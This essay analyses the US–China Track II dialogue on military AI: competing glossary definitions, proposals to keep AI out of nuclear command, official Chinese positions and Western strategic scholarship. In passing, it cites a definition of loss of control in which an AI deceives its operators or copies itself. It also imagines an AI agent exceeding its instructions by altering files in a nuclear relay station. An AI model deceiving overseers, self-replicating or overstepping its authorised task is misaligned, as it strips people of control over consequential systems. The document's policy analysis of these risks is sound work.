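Reliable inspection of military software is a long way off, but rivals can still learn what the other side means by its terms. Chinese and American experts have been trying to do this since October 2019 in a Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks that both governments know about. Tsinghua's CISS runs it with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

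### How the talks work

Xiao Qian said at a webinar in January 2025 that Brookings had suggested the dialogue to Fu Ying after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. The transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), gives a fairly frank account of the talks. Chris Meserole, who helped start them on the American side, recalled that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race while the two countries barely discussed it with each other. Meserole also hoped that any rules the two leading powers worked out would spread to other countries, as some nuclear rules had.

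According to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the businessman Andrew Forrest, paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries. The talks moved online during the pandemic. Xiao and colleagues report that the two teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

For the first few years the teams published nothing, which Meserole thinks made it easier to speak openly. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole valued these because a government that thinks its rival ignores the dangers has an excuse to cut corners itself.

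Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution designed war games for the group. Schneider didn't specify in the scenarios which country had caused the accident, and when the experts met in person, Chinese and Americans played on the same team. The Chinese side sometimes wrote the scenarios. Schneider found that the differences between the two sides' scenarios showed what each feared most.

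Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) lists 17 members of the Chinese team. They include Xiao, Chen Qi, Zhu Rongsheng and Wu Riqiang, all connected with Tsinghua, and Qi Haotian of Peking University. Two are retired PLA senior colonels who worked at the National Defense University. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan has also taken part in the dialogue. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, was leading the American team by early 2025.

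The military is therefore closer to these talks than one might expect of an unofficial dialogue. But Schneider warned the webinar's audience that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either country's armed forces.

### One phrase, two glossaries

Zhu called for a joint glossary of AI terms in 2021, and a working group began on one in 2023. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings proposed 42, with 25 on both lists. That September the experts still planned a joint text, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). In August 2024 they published two separate glossaries instead.

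That was less than they had planned, but Xiao told the webinar that the five recognised nuclear powers had needed ten years to agree on the joint glossary of nuclear terms they published in 2022. Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said its purpose was partly to understand why the two sides define terms differently.

Brookings (2024) added nine terms to the American glossary in March 2025 and one more on 20 January 2026. Tsinghua CISS published its own additions in two parts. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) followed a meeting in Munich at which the two sides proposed 20 terms about risk and each defined nine. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) came out on 20 January 2026 and deals with "loss of control", which was probably also the term Brookings added that day.

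The entries for three terms differ in ways that could matter. The first two Chinese entries come from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

| Term | Chinese entry | American entry |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | "Not an official military term". People confirm the target, and confirm again before the strike, instead of relying only on sensors or software. | Operators decide consciously and know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. Engineers have tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it. |
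| Autonomous weapon | Repeats China's 2022 working paper, which would ban "unacceptable" weapons and regulate the others. | Selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, even if an operator can still stop it. |
| Loss of control | No established definition for AI. In general, a person or machine departs from the rules or from human wishes, or people can no longer manage it. | People can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. |

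The Chinese entry on human control is mainly about when a person must act, while the American one is mainly about what that person must know. Suppose an American officer who knows an area well sends a tested drone there at noon to attack any missile battery that switches on its radar. At 12:10 the two leaders agree by telephone to hold fire. The drone attacks at 12:20, before the recall order arrives. Under the American entry, this could count as meaningful human control. If Washington had promised such control, a Chinese general using the Chinese entry would assume that somebody had confirmed the strike at 12:20, after the leaders had agreed to hold fire.

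The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A Chinese officer might be given ten seconds to confirm a target that software has labelled hostile, and confirm it. This would meet the Chinese definition but probably not the American one, because the officer knew only the label. If the target turned out to be a rescue ship, Americans relying on their own definition would find it hard to believe that the officer didn't know.

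The phrase "loss of control" could be misunderstood in a hotline message. If Beijing reported that it had lost control of an underwater drone, it might mean only that the rudder had jammed. An American officer who knew only the American definition might think the machine was deceiving its operators and decide to destroy it. The Chinese definition also covers people who break the rules, so the same message could mean that a captain had ignored orders.

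The autonomous-weapon entries differ mainly because each side copied its government's definition. The American definition comes from a Pentagon directive and the Chinese one from Beijing's paper. The Chinese experts had no official definition of meaningful human control to repeat, so they wrote their own, which makes that entry more useful.

Brookings' entry for "strategic stability" is also unusual for an American text. It describes a condition in which neither side has a rational reason to start using military force, nuclear or not, and it leaves out arms races. Ding and Jiang's definition is more traditional on both points.

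### Separate answers to the same questions

The group's 2025 paper on military AI, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, also consists of separately signed parts. Sisson, a Brookings researcher, describes how a crisis involving AI would unfold. The other three contributors are Kahl, Xiao and CISS fellow Sun Chenghao.

Sisson divides a crisis into four phases. In the first, a technical failure occurs or a government decides to use an AI system in a dangerous way. The system then acts, the action has effects, and the harmed country responds, possibly with AI systems of its own that could start the cycle again. Governments can try to make the first phase rarer, which Sisson calls governance, or to limit the damage afterwards, which Sisson calls preparedness.

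They also have to choose which dangers to deal with first. Sisson says they could rank them by probability multiplied by seriousness, by the number of scenarios people can foresee, or by how soon a technology will be ready for use. Sisson admits that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities and no reason to trust one method more than another.

Sun accepts the framework but wants something more definite. Sun would start with technologies close to deployment and keep watching less mature ones in case they advance suddenly. Sun also suggests logging AI errors by type and distinguishing those engineers can explain from those they can't.

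Sun's best point is that in many systems people nominally supervise, the human role is often only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". This exposes a weakness in the Chinese glossary's entry on human control, because an officer can confirm every step without having a real choice.

Like Ding and Jiang, Kahl thinks limits on military AI would be hard to verify, and so lists steps that would help even without inspection. The two countries could warn each other about exercises with drone swarms, agree on how to report accidents, and use verification codes so that nobody could fake an official call with AI. They could also promise that a person would authorise every use of a weapon in peacetime encounters.

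Xiao's reply is more political. Kahl lists promises that armed forces could start keeping soon, while Xiao (2025) mostly describes the relationship in which they might make them. Xiao says the two countries are caught in a security dilemma and calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Xiao also proposes some practical work, including exchanges on AI safety and clear "red lines" around subjects too sensitive for cooperation. Like Kahl, Xiao wants official channels to stay open in a crisis.

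The 2021 report by SIIS and Carnegie had already described this difference. It says Chinese officials think trust must come before the two sides can settle concrete disputes, while American officials think concrete actions build trust. Sun's reply doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since Sun asks for political trust but also for advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations.

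The June 2026 CISS report by Xiao and colleagues contains only Chinese contributions. In it, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and argues that both sides should also consider AI's benefits. Sun would ask Britain, France and Russia to join the promise that people will control nuclear weapons, and would extend it to other strategic weapons once Track II experts had worked out which ones. Sun is also wary of rushing into substantive talks between the two militaries and prefers to build on principles they already share.

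In the essay, Dong proposes that the two governments take a few hours to check a suspicious video before either responds in public. Dong's model is the Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963 after one of Khrushchev's messages during the Cuban missile crisis took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode.

### Software inside a nuclear command network

The two sides wrote a joint text on one subject, the effects cyberattacks could have on nuclear command. Experts from SIIS and the Carnegie Endowment studied the subject for four years and checked the English and Chinese versions word by word. Li Bin of Tsinghua was a co-author, and the Chinese team consulted Cai Cuihong and Shen Yi of Fudan. In *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021) were most worried about intrusions whose purpose the victim can't determine. For example, an attacker interested only in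 conventional forces might attack a communications network that also serves nuclear forces.

They discussed a promise not to break into the core of each other's nuclear command systems, which could work in any of three ways:

- The two governments could agree on a general description of the core.
- Each could give the other a list of protected systems.
- Neither would list anything, but a government that found an intruder in a core system would tell the other, which would then withdraw at once.

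The third version is the most practical because a government reveals only a system that its rival has already entered, whereas Jiang's 2026 proposal for protecting such sites would require each government to reveal which ones matter.

The Chinese participants generally welcomed the promise, while most of the Americans thought it inadvisable or impractical. The Americans stressed a shared interest in another proposal, that each government should control hackers who work for it or from its territory, but the Chinese doubted that it was feasible in the political climate. Each side was keener on the limit that it probably expected to restrict the other more. China believes the United States has the stronger cyber forces, so a ban on intrusions would restrain Washington most.

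A milder proposal was to require senior leaders to approve any cyber operation against nuclear command. In the 2025 paper, Kahl proposed that both countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command. This came closer to what the Chinese experts had wanted in 2021, though it would still allow interference without AI.

The latest proposals appeared in September 2026, shortly before Xi met Donald Trump in Washington. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American perspective by Sisson with a Chinese one by Jiang. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports what each of them wants:

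| | Sisson | Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Only people may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's systems | AI must never attack these systems autonomously |
| Nuclear weapons | | AI must never decide by itself to use them |
| Civilian systems | The same rule as for nuclear command, where the infrastructure is strategically important | Protection for energy, finance and healthcare |
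| Communication | | A military hotline for AI incidents |
| Definitions | | A shared meaning for "meaningful human control" |

Both would still allow a cyberattack on nuclear command if a person ordered it, which makes them much weaker than the promise discussed in 2021. Sisson's rule, as reported, is also weaker in one respect than the requirement for senior approval, because it doesn't specify how senior the person must be. It mainly protects against accidents, such as an AI agent exceeding its instructions.

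Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent changing files in a satellite station that relays nuclear orders. Washington says over the hotline that the agent was only meant to map the network and that nobody authorised the changes. This may be true, but Washington would say the same if it had ordered the attack.

Qi's essay in the June report offers a partial solution. Qi wants the channel to concentrate on establishing what is happening and leave the question of blame for later. The two sides would agree in advance on a short list of facts to exchange:

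- the time window in which the incident happened
- the sector it affected
- how confident they are about who caused it
- any signs that someone faked the evidence
- what they have done to contain it

The last item helps most, because the other side can sometimes check it. If Washington says it has shut the agent down, the engineers can see whether the changes stop. If they do, Beijing has a reason to wait, though this doesn't prove the intrusion was an accident.

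The hotline also needs someone who is allowed to reply. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials don't want to talk to Americans until the top leadership has settled its response, which "may take days if not longer". A duty officer with standing permission to send Qi's five items could answer much sooner, but persuading Beijing to give that permission may be harder than building the hotline.

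### Did governments listen?

Participants' favourite example is the Xi–Biden statement of November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said at the webinar that participants in the dialogue had already agreed on this aim and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and traced the statement to the glossaries, which had come out only eleven weeks earlier.

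The dialogue had ways to reach officials. Kahl had served in the Biden administration, and CISS does research for the Chinese Foreign Ministry. Zhu and Chen, both on the Chinese team, had helped write the 2023 review that proposed such a pledge. Some influence is therefore plausible, especially in Beijing, but everyone who claims the talks had influence helped to run or pay for them.

Another, simpler explanation is that Washington had already promised to keep a human in the loop, and neither president gave up anything by repeating the principle. The wording also shows little trace of the glossaries. The statement refers to "human control" without defining it. In the Chinese glossary, "human control" is another name for controllability, which requires that people can direct, supervise and stop a system but not that they confirm each strike. The Chinese account of the September 2026 summit,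 quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), uses the phrase the same way. Leaders' statements are rarely precise, but it is a poor sign that Jiang was still asking for a shared definition that month.

Governments may also influence scholars. One sign is that in the autonomous-weapon entries, both teams mostly passed on what their governments had already published. That is still useful to the other side, though officials could have done it themselves.

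Xiao admitted that tension between the two countries had limited the dialogue's progress and that American sanctions made meetings harder. Qi writes that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. He says the next step is to get past bureaucratic barriers and bring the results into military decisions, which suggests the armed forces haven't used those results much so far.

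Jiang judges that policymakers ignored the 2021 report. The later proposals support this, since experts were still asking in 2025 and 2026 for milder limits than those the report had discussed. Lack of access doesn't explain this, because both teams had consulted current and former government experts while writing the report. The report describes one obstacle that more research couldn't remove. Washington wanted China to admit that it had offensive cyber weapons, and China wanted Washington to admit that American ones were superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate.

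A better test of the scholars' influence is the channel for AI incidents that, according to Washington, the two governments agreed at the September summit to set up. American officials had proposed it to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, shortly beforehand. Qi had asked for something similar in June, and Jiang earlier in September. The timing suggests they may have had some influence, but the hotline is an old idea, and the governments could have thought of it without them. Lonergan points out that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and treats it as a way to build confidence. If its rules eventually call for something as specific as signs of faked evidence, that would be stronger evidence that officials had read Qi.

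## How closely do they follow the official Chinese position?

The scholars cite government documents and repeat many of the government's complaints about the United States. Officials may also have borrowed from the scholars. The scholars depart from the official position mainly when they propose specific limits and when they doubt that keeping people in control will be enough.

### The official record up to March 2026

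In Geneva in December 2021, Li Song presented what Xinhua (2021) reported was China's first proposal for regulating military AI. In that proposal, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), Beijing asks all countries, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage and never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. Beijing says people must keep weapons under their control, be able to suspend them at any time, and bear the final responsibility. It also asks for limits on the military use of AI data but doesn't say which data it means.

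These requests apply to everyone and set no measurable limits. A country that thinks it is behind also loses little by giving up "absolute military advantage." The paper doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

Xi and Biden addressed AI in nuclear command in their November 2024 statement. RSIS stresses that this was a political declaration with no legal force. In October 2025 its analysts thought further steps were unlikely in the short term, partly because Beijing would avoid anything that restricted its military modernisation. So far, their forecast has been correct for AI in nuclear command.

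A month later, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the country's first white paper on arms control since 2005. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warned that it might disappoint readers who wanted more openness about China's arsenal. The white paper's short section on military AI repeats much of the 2021 paper and adds the idea of "human primacy", meaning that people rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war.

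That section omits three of the 2021 requests: that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, that countries restrain their research, and that they limit military use of AI data. Beijing hasn't withdrawn them, since the white paper cites the earlier document with approval. The 2021 paper mostly tells countries what to do, but the new section also describes what China is doing. It states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and is advancing its "military intelligence", meaning the use of AI in its armed forces, in line with global military trends and its own security needs.

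It is hard to say what would break that promise, because armed forces that develop in line with global trends will speed up whenever their rivals do. Ding and Jiang describe the arms race in much the same way.

The white paper also leaves out the Xi–Biden statement from a year earlier, although it mentions that China and the United States agreed in 1998 not to target their nuclear weapons at each other. The Chinese government hasn't explained the omission.

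In February 2026, representatives of 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on the responsible use of military AI. Only 35 signed the declaration, and China and the United States were not among them, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, spoke of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had used nearly the same phrase in April 2025. In its summary of Li's remarks, the ministry didn't explain why China didn't sign.

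Jin Liang, a reporter for the Party newspaper *Beijing Daily*, wrote that China found the phrase "responsible use" vague and feared that the rules would lock in the lead of the countries that had moved first. Jin added that China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop and deploy its own systems. Jin accused Washington of refusing to sign to keep its freedom of action, then gave much the same reason for Beijing's decision in milder terms. This is one journalist's interpretation, but it explains China's decision better than the ministry did.

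The next official statement used human primacy, which had started as a principle for all countries, to criticise the United States. On 11 March 2026 a journalist asked the defense ministry about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, answered that such choices let AI influence war decisions too much and give algorithms "the power to determine life and death", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

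### Three meetings between Xi and Trump

China and the US agreed at the May 2026 meeting to hold talks on AI. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they announced the channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries and scheduled a round of AI talks for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details.

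In Xinhua's account of his press briefing on the visit, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi mentions making "good use of AI dialogue mechanisms" and preventing the misuse of AI, but not the incident channel. In October he told two American visitors that China and the United States should jointly write globally applicable rules and keep AI development under human control (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

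The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI, which he, like the rest of the Trump administration, calls "SI", for superintelligence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks. China's own account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), on the government's website.

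| | Bessent's account | China's account |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The two presidents agreed | Xi said that the two countries should do it |
| Subject | Military decisions | AI in general |
| Requirement | A human must be involved | AI must always remain under human control |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two accounts are compatible, because AI that is always under human control would also be under human control in war. But the Chinese account doesn't confirm that Xi agreed to anything about military decisions. Chinese readouts do record agreements, and this one reports that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for their relationship. Its sentence on AI also closely resembles what Wang had told the American visitors four weeks earlier, so it seems more like a standard phrase than a description of a new agreement.

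Bessent's version also has problems, because it contains at least two different rules. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general approved an air campaign and software then chose and attacked 400 targets without asking anyone, the campaign would obey the second rule, because the general was involved in launching it. It would break the first rule if each attack counts as a decision.

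The second rule also doesn't cover small incidents. A shore battery that fires on a destroyer hasn't launched a major operation, but Qi and Zhu worry about this kind of clash. No published text settles which rule the presidents meant, if either.

Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Beijing has always treated military AI and access to technology together. Its 2021 paper on military AI ends by calling for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science and technology, and scholars such as Su and Jia also object to the chip rules.

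Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also met that day, for the first time as a group. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points and doesn't mention AI. Its last point promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but sets no date. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. At the meeting, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms and Putin offered to cooperate on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), but neither connected the two subjects.

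Xi and Trump are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Point by point

The scholars' positions compare with the government's as follows:

| Subject | Government texts | University scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame | "A certain country" that seeks superiority | Zhu, Ding and Jiang mostly blame Washington; Qi says both countries seek advantage |
| No first use | Unconditional; all five recognised nuclear powers should adopt it | Jiang reports its benefits and wants both sides to discuss them |
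| Launch on warning | The white paper doesn't rule it out | Ding and Jiang want every nuclear power to give it up |
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command | Condemn attacks on critical infrastructure in general | Jiang wants a specific mutual promise about AI systems |
| Nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | The white paper doesn't discuss them | Jiang wants a ban |
| Where to negotiate | The United Nations | Mostly between Beijing and Washington first |
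| China's own military AI | Develop it without joining a race | Ding and Jiang advise a build-up; Qi thinks a race is under way |

The scholars are closest to the government on who is to blame for the danger. Jiang opens the 2026 brief with the white paper's claim that the danger comes from the unilateralism of particular countries, not from technology itself. Jiang keeps some distance by calling this "Beijing's view", but then makes much the same case about Starlink satellites, missile defence and American hacking. However, the scholars name the United States, while the white paper usually refers to "a certain country".

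Part of this agreement needs no political explanation, since Washington did leave the treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles, and a Chinese specialist could object to that without prompting. The scholars' accounts of why the arms race is getting worse are weaker because they hardly mention China's new silos, which the white paper doesn't mention at all.

Qi departs furthest from the official account. Qi notes that China has repeatedly denied seeking an AI arms race, and writes in the same sentence that neither country is willing to appear weak. Qi adds that "neither side is motivated merely by a desire to preserve the status quo", because both want to use the technology to change things in their favour. The white paper, by contrast, presents a stronger Chinese military as always good for peace. Three months after the defense ministry criticized the Pentagon, Qi credited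 the Pentagon with real restraint, citing its requirement for human judgement and senior review of certain autonomous weapons. Qi finds the two countries' principles "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit".

The scholars sometimes ask for less than the government does on no first use of nuclear weapons. China gave the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty on mutual no first use in 1994 and proposed the idea again in July 2024. Jiang suggests discussing the policy rather than asking Washington to adopt it, and attributes the recommendation to "some Chinese experts". This is probably because American officials have heard the demand for thirty years and wouldn't be interested in hearing it again.

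Ding and Jiang's advice to arm is consistent with the official position, despite its talk of peace, because the white paper also combines a build-up with calls for global rules. Li Chijiang similarly announced in Spain that China would advance military AI and refrain from an arms race. Chinese experts often justify faster investment by pointing to the American lead, according to *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, an earlier study from CSET at Georgetown University. Officials avoid that argument in public because it would mean admitting that China is racing to catch up.

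Another difference is in the meaning of "strategic stability". Xi and Wang now describe the whole relationship with Washington as one of "constructive strategic stability", which Wang explains as respect, fairness and reciprocity. His explanation covers sovereignty, social systems and trade but doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so the new slogan fits Cai's composite definition better than Ding and Jiang's narrow one. Scholars have to choose between two official meanings, however, because the white paper uses the term in its military sense when criticising missile defence and AI for upsetting the balance between attack and defence.

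The most important difference is over human control. Government texts treat the danger as manageable if weapons stay under human control. Ding and Jiang think that a person in the loop will end up relying on the machine. Qi writes that the problem isn't simply who controls the button, because armed forces are embedding AI at many points in systems where people and machines work together. Ding and Jiang warn only about American nuclear command, while Qi's warning covers both countries.

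### Which humans should be in control?

In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, published in the *Journal of Contemporary China*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) use official, military and academic sources to map the Chinese debate on the ethics of military AI, including what "human control" means in China. They call this the first systematic attempt to map the debate. They conclude that Chinese authors take ethics seriously and argue about it, but on different terms from Western authors.

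One argument is that ethics depends on sovereignty, so each country sets its own standards and no universal code binds them all. The 2021 position paper partly supports this, since Beijing asks armed forces to observe "national or regional ethical norms". But in the same passage, Beijing also appeals to the common values of humanity and requires new weapons to comply with international humanitarian law.

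The second principle is Party-led human control. Western campaigners who ask for human control usually want someone to consider the people a weapon may kill. Under the Chinese principle, control also means that no machine or officer acts against the Party's wishes. An officer who refused an unlawful order would therefore be exercising human judgement in the campaigners' sense but breaking control in the Chinese sense. The official texts on AI mention people rather than the Party, but the white paper calls for control over weapons to "prevent unauthorized actions" and describes nuclear units that follow the orders of the Central Military Commission exactly. Jiang's proposed pledge on nuclear weapons, which would keep control with national leaders, fits this principle.

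Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson argue that China uses ambiguity strategically, so that it can cooperate abroad without limiting its security policy. Jin's remark about needing room to deploy supports this. But intention is hard to prove from wording alone, because diplomats write vaguely for many reasons, and Bessent was no clearer about what "major" means.

The army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, gives a different view of who should be in control. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of its articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, about 57,000 of which dealt with AI, command or Party control. Lim used keyword combinations to find articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it.

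The number of such articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper nearly always gives the same reason, that a commander can bear responsibility for a war but an algorithm can't. Lim takes the increase as a sign of growing insistence, but coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share of AI articles that make the point rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. The newspaper has mostly repeated its view rather than become more insistent.

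Articles defending human command used operational language more than 20 times as often as the language of Party control. This probably doesn't contradict the second of Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson's principles, since Lim cautions that professional duty and Party control overlap in the PLA and that keywords measure vocabulary, not purpose. An officer can defend the commander's authority as a military necessity while taking for granted that the commander obeys the Party. The two studies also drew on different sources. Earlier researchers had much less material. Metcalf (2022) found only a handful of somewhat authoritative PLA sources on AI ethics.

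*PLA Daily* calls commanders irreplaceable, but the military is losing senior ones. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two senior generals with substantial operational experience. That left the Central Military Commission with two members, Xi and a career discipline inspector. In March, three American researchers who had studied thousands of PLA procurement requests suggested in *Foreign Affairs* that China's leaders may turn to AI decision aids because they don't trust their own officers. Lim finds almost no support in *PLA Daily* for substituting AI for officers, and concludes that if it is happening, Xi is imposing it against the PLA's stated view.

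The evidence about Xi's motives is thin. Outsiders don't know for certain why the two generals fell from power, and buying decision aids isn't the same as replacing commanders. But the episode is a reason not to read "human control" in official statements as a promise that experienced officers will make the decisions, because the phrase would also cover a single leader deciding from a screen.

The PLA also worries about much lower ranks. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), an Indian study, a *PLA Daily* article about ChatGPT warned that heavy reliance on language models in combat might override the rules and manuals troops had trained with. That is close to the automation bias that concerns Ding and Jiang, and here a Chinese military newspaper discusses it as a problem for soldiers in general, not just Americans.

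### How much agreement can prove

Lim treats *PLA Daily* as evidence of what the PLA is willing to endorse, not of what officers believe, because nothing appears in it without permission. University scholars have more freedom, but the Party also oversees their journals, and an article attacking the no-first-use policy or accusing Beijing of arms racing would be a risk for its author and editor.

Published agreement with the official position is weak evidence of what scholars believe if many who doubt it still keep to it in print. In a hypothetical group of 100 scholars, 50 sincerely share the official view on some question and 50 don't. If 45 of the doubters keep to the official view in print, 95 scholars appear to agree with the government, but only 53 percent of those 95 mean it. That is barely more than the 50 percent in the whole group. The five who disagree in print are much more informative,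 because all five are doubters.

Even open disagreement with the official position may not be independent, since a government may be glad to have a professor suggest something it can later disown. Jiang's proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft could be such a trial balloon or Jiang's own idea, and outsiders can't tell which from the text.

Silence is even harder to interpret. Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles that connect AI with the quality of its data, and a growing number about officers who falsify reports. None of them mentions that officers frightened by the purges may send their superiors false reports, which would mislead the army's AI. Either the writers have not noticed this connection or they are not allowed to print it, and Lim's argument relies only on the second explanation. The same two explanations could account for the university scholars' silence about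 China's own warning systems.

The scholars' views are most informative on questions where the government has taken no public position, because scholars then gain little by taking one side over the other and are more likely to write what they believe. Beijing has never said whether AI can find hidden missile launchers, and Jia and Wang openly disagree with Ding and Jiang about it. RSIS likewise notes that Chinese experts debate AI's role in nuclear command, a subject that official documents avoid.

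## Where do they part from Western strategic studies?

Chinese scholars mostly use American ideas in their arguments, so the quarrel over hidden launchers could have taken place in an American journal. The classical approach to strategic stability comes from Schelling. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, did much to develop the concept of the security dilemma, which Zhu uses. On the hunt for mobile launchers, Ding and Jiang cite Long and Green, and Horowitz cites a similar 2017 article by two other Americans, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts who based their list of nuclear uses for AI on an article by James Johnson, the British scholar whom Zhu also cites.

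Western authors draw much less on Chinese research. Horowitz's article has more than 80 footnotes, and the only Chinese research in them is a 2013 study of overconfident company managers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recommends nine works on the subject, two of them by Qi Haotian and Li Xiang.

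Chinese and Western scholars also have much the same concerns, including false alarms, the tracking of submarines and officers who trust software too much. For *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin used a chatbot in February 2025 to search for publications since 2022. He found several hundred, most of them negative about AI in nuclear weapons systems. The search was rough and excluded writing by the American military, which is probably more favourable.

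### Horowitz on trust

Horowitz directs Perry World House and was a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024. The 2026 article defines strategic stability as a situation in which countries see the balance of power as stable, so that any war between them would be deliberate. This definition also covers conventional war and, unlike Ding and Jiang's, leaves out arms races.

Horowitz first sets out the case that AI is dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If armed forces trust AI more, a future officer in his position may defer to the machine, or the position may no longer exist. AI could also make missiles easier to find, and overconfident leaders might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Fast conventional war could push governments toward launch on warning, or toward letting junior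 commanders fire without further orders.

The opposing argument is that "militaries want their systems to work" and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, so they have little obvious reason to fully automate early warning. Uncrewed craft that stay out for months might even make a small arsenal safer.

Horowitz thinks there isn't enough evidence to choose between the two cases, and that each may be right at a different time. The article describes three stages in the life of a technology:

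- **Automation bias.** People think the technology works better than it does. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their crews relied on faulty identification.
- **Trust gap.** The technology improves, but earlier failures have made people wary. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles after better ones were available.
- **Calibration.** With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

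The first stage is the most dangerous, because officers may believe a false alarm. In the second they may dismiss a real one.

This model is weak because nuclear warning offers little experience to learn from. Officers can find out how often a system raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss a real attack. Armed forces might therefore never reach the third stage. Two rivals could also be in different stages, with one side's officers ignoring warnings that the other's would believe.

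Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a government is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. Such confidence may explain why senior American officials sound unenthusiastic about using AI this way, while North Korea and Pakistan might be more tempted.

Trinkunas and Lin (2026) are less measured. In their *Introduction* to the collection containing Horowitz's article, they write that emerging technologies "call into question the prospects for strategic stability".

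### Depp and Scharre on what a human must do

Michael Depp and Paul Scharre focus less on whether AI is good or bad for stability than on what "a human in the loop" should mean. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), they think AI could strengthen deterrence by improving early warning and making retaliation more certain, but they doubt that a person could watch a machine for hours and then suddenly spot its mistake.

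They wanted the Pentagon to settle practical questions. One was whether an officer could bring the president an algorithm's recommendation without first examining the data. Another was how software should word its warnings. If it detects a missile being fuelled, it could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch", but the second phrase adds a conclusion that the sensor data don't support. They also asked whether two AI systems trained on different data should have to agree before anyone believed a warning. The false-alarm arithmetic supports them on this last point.

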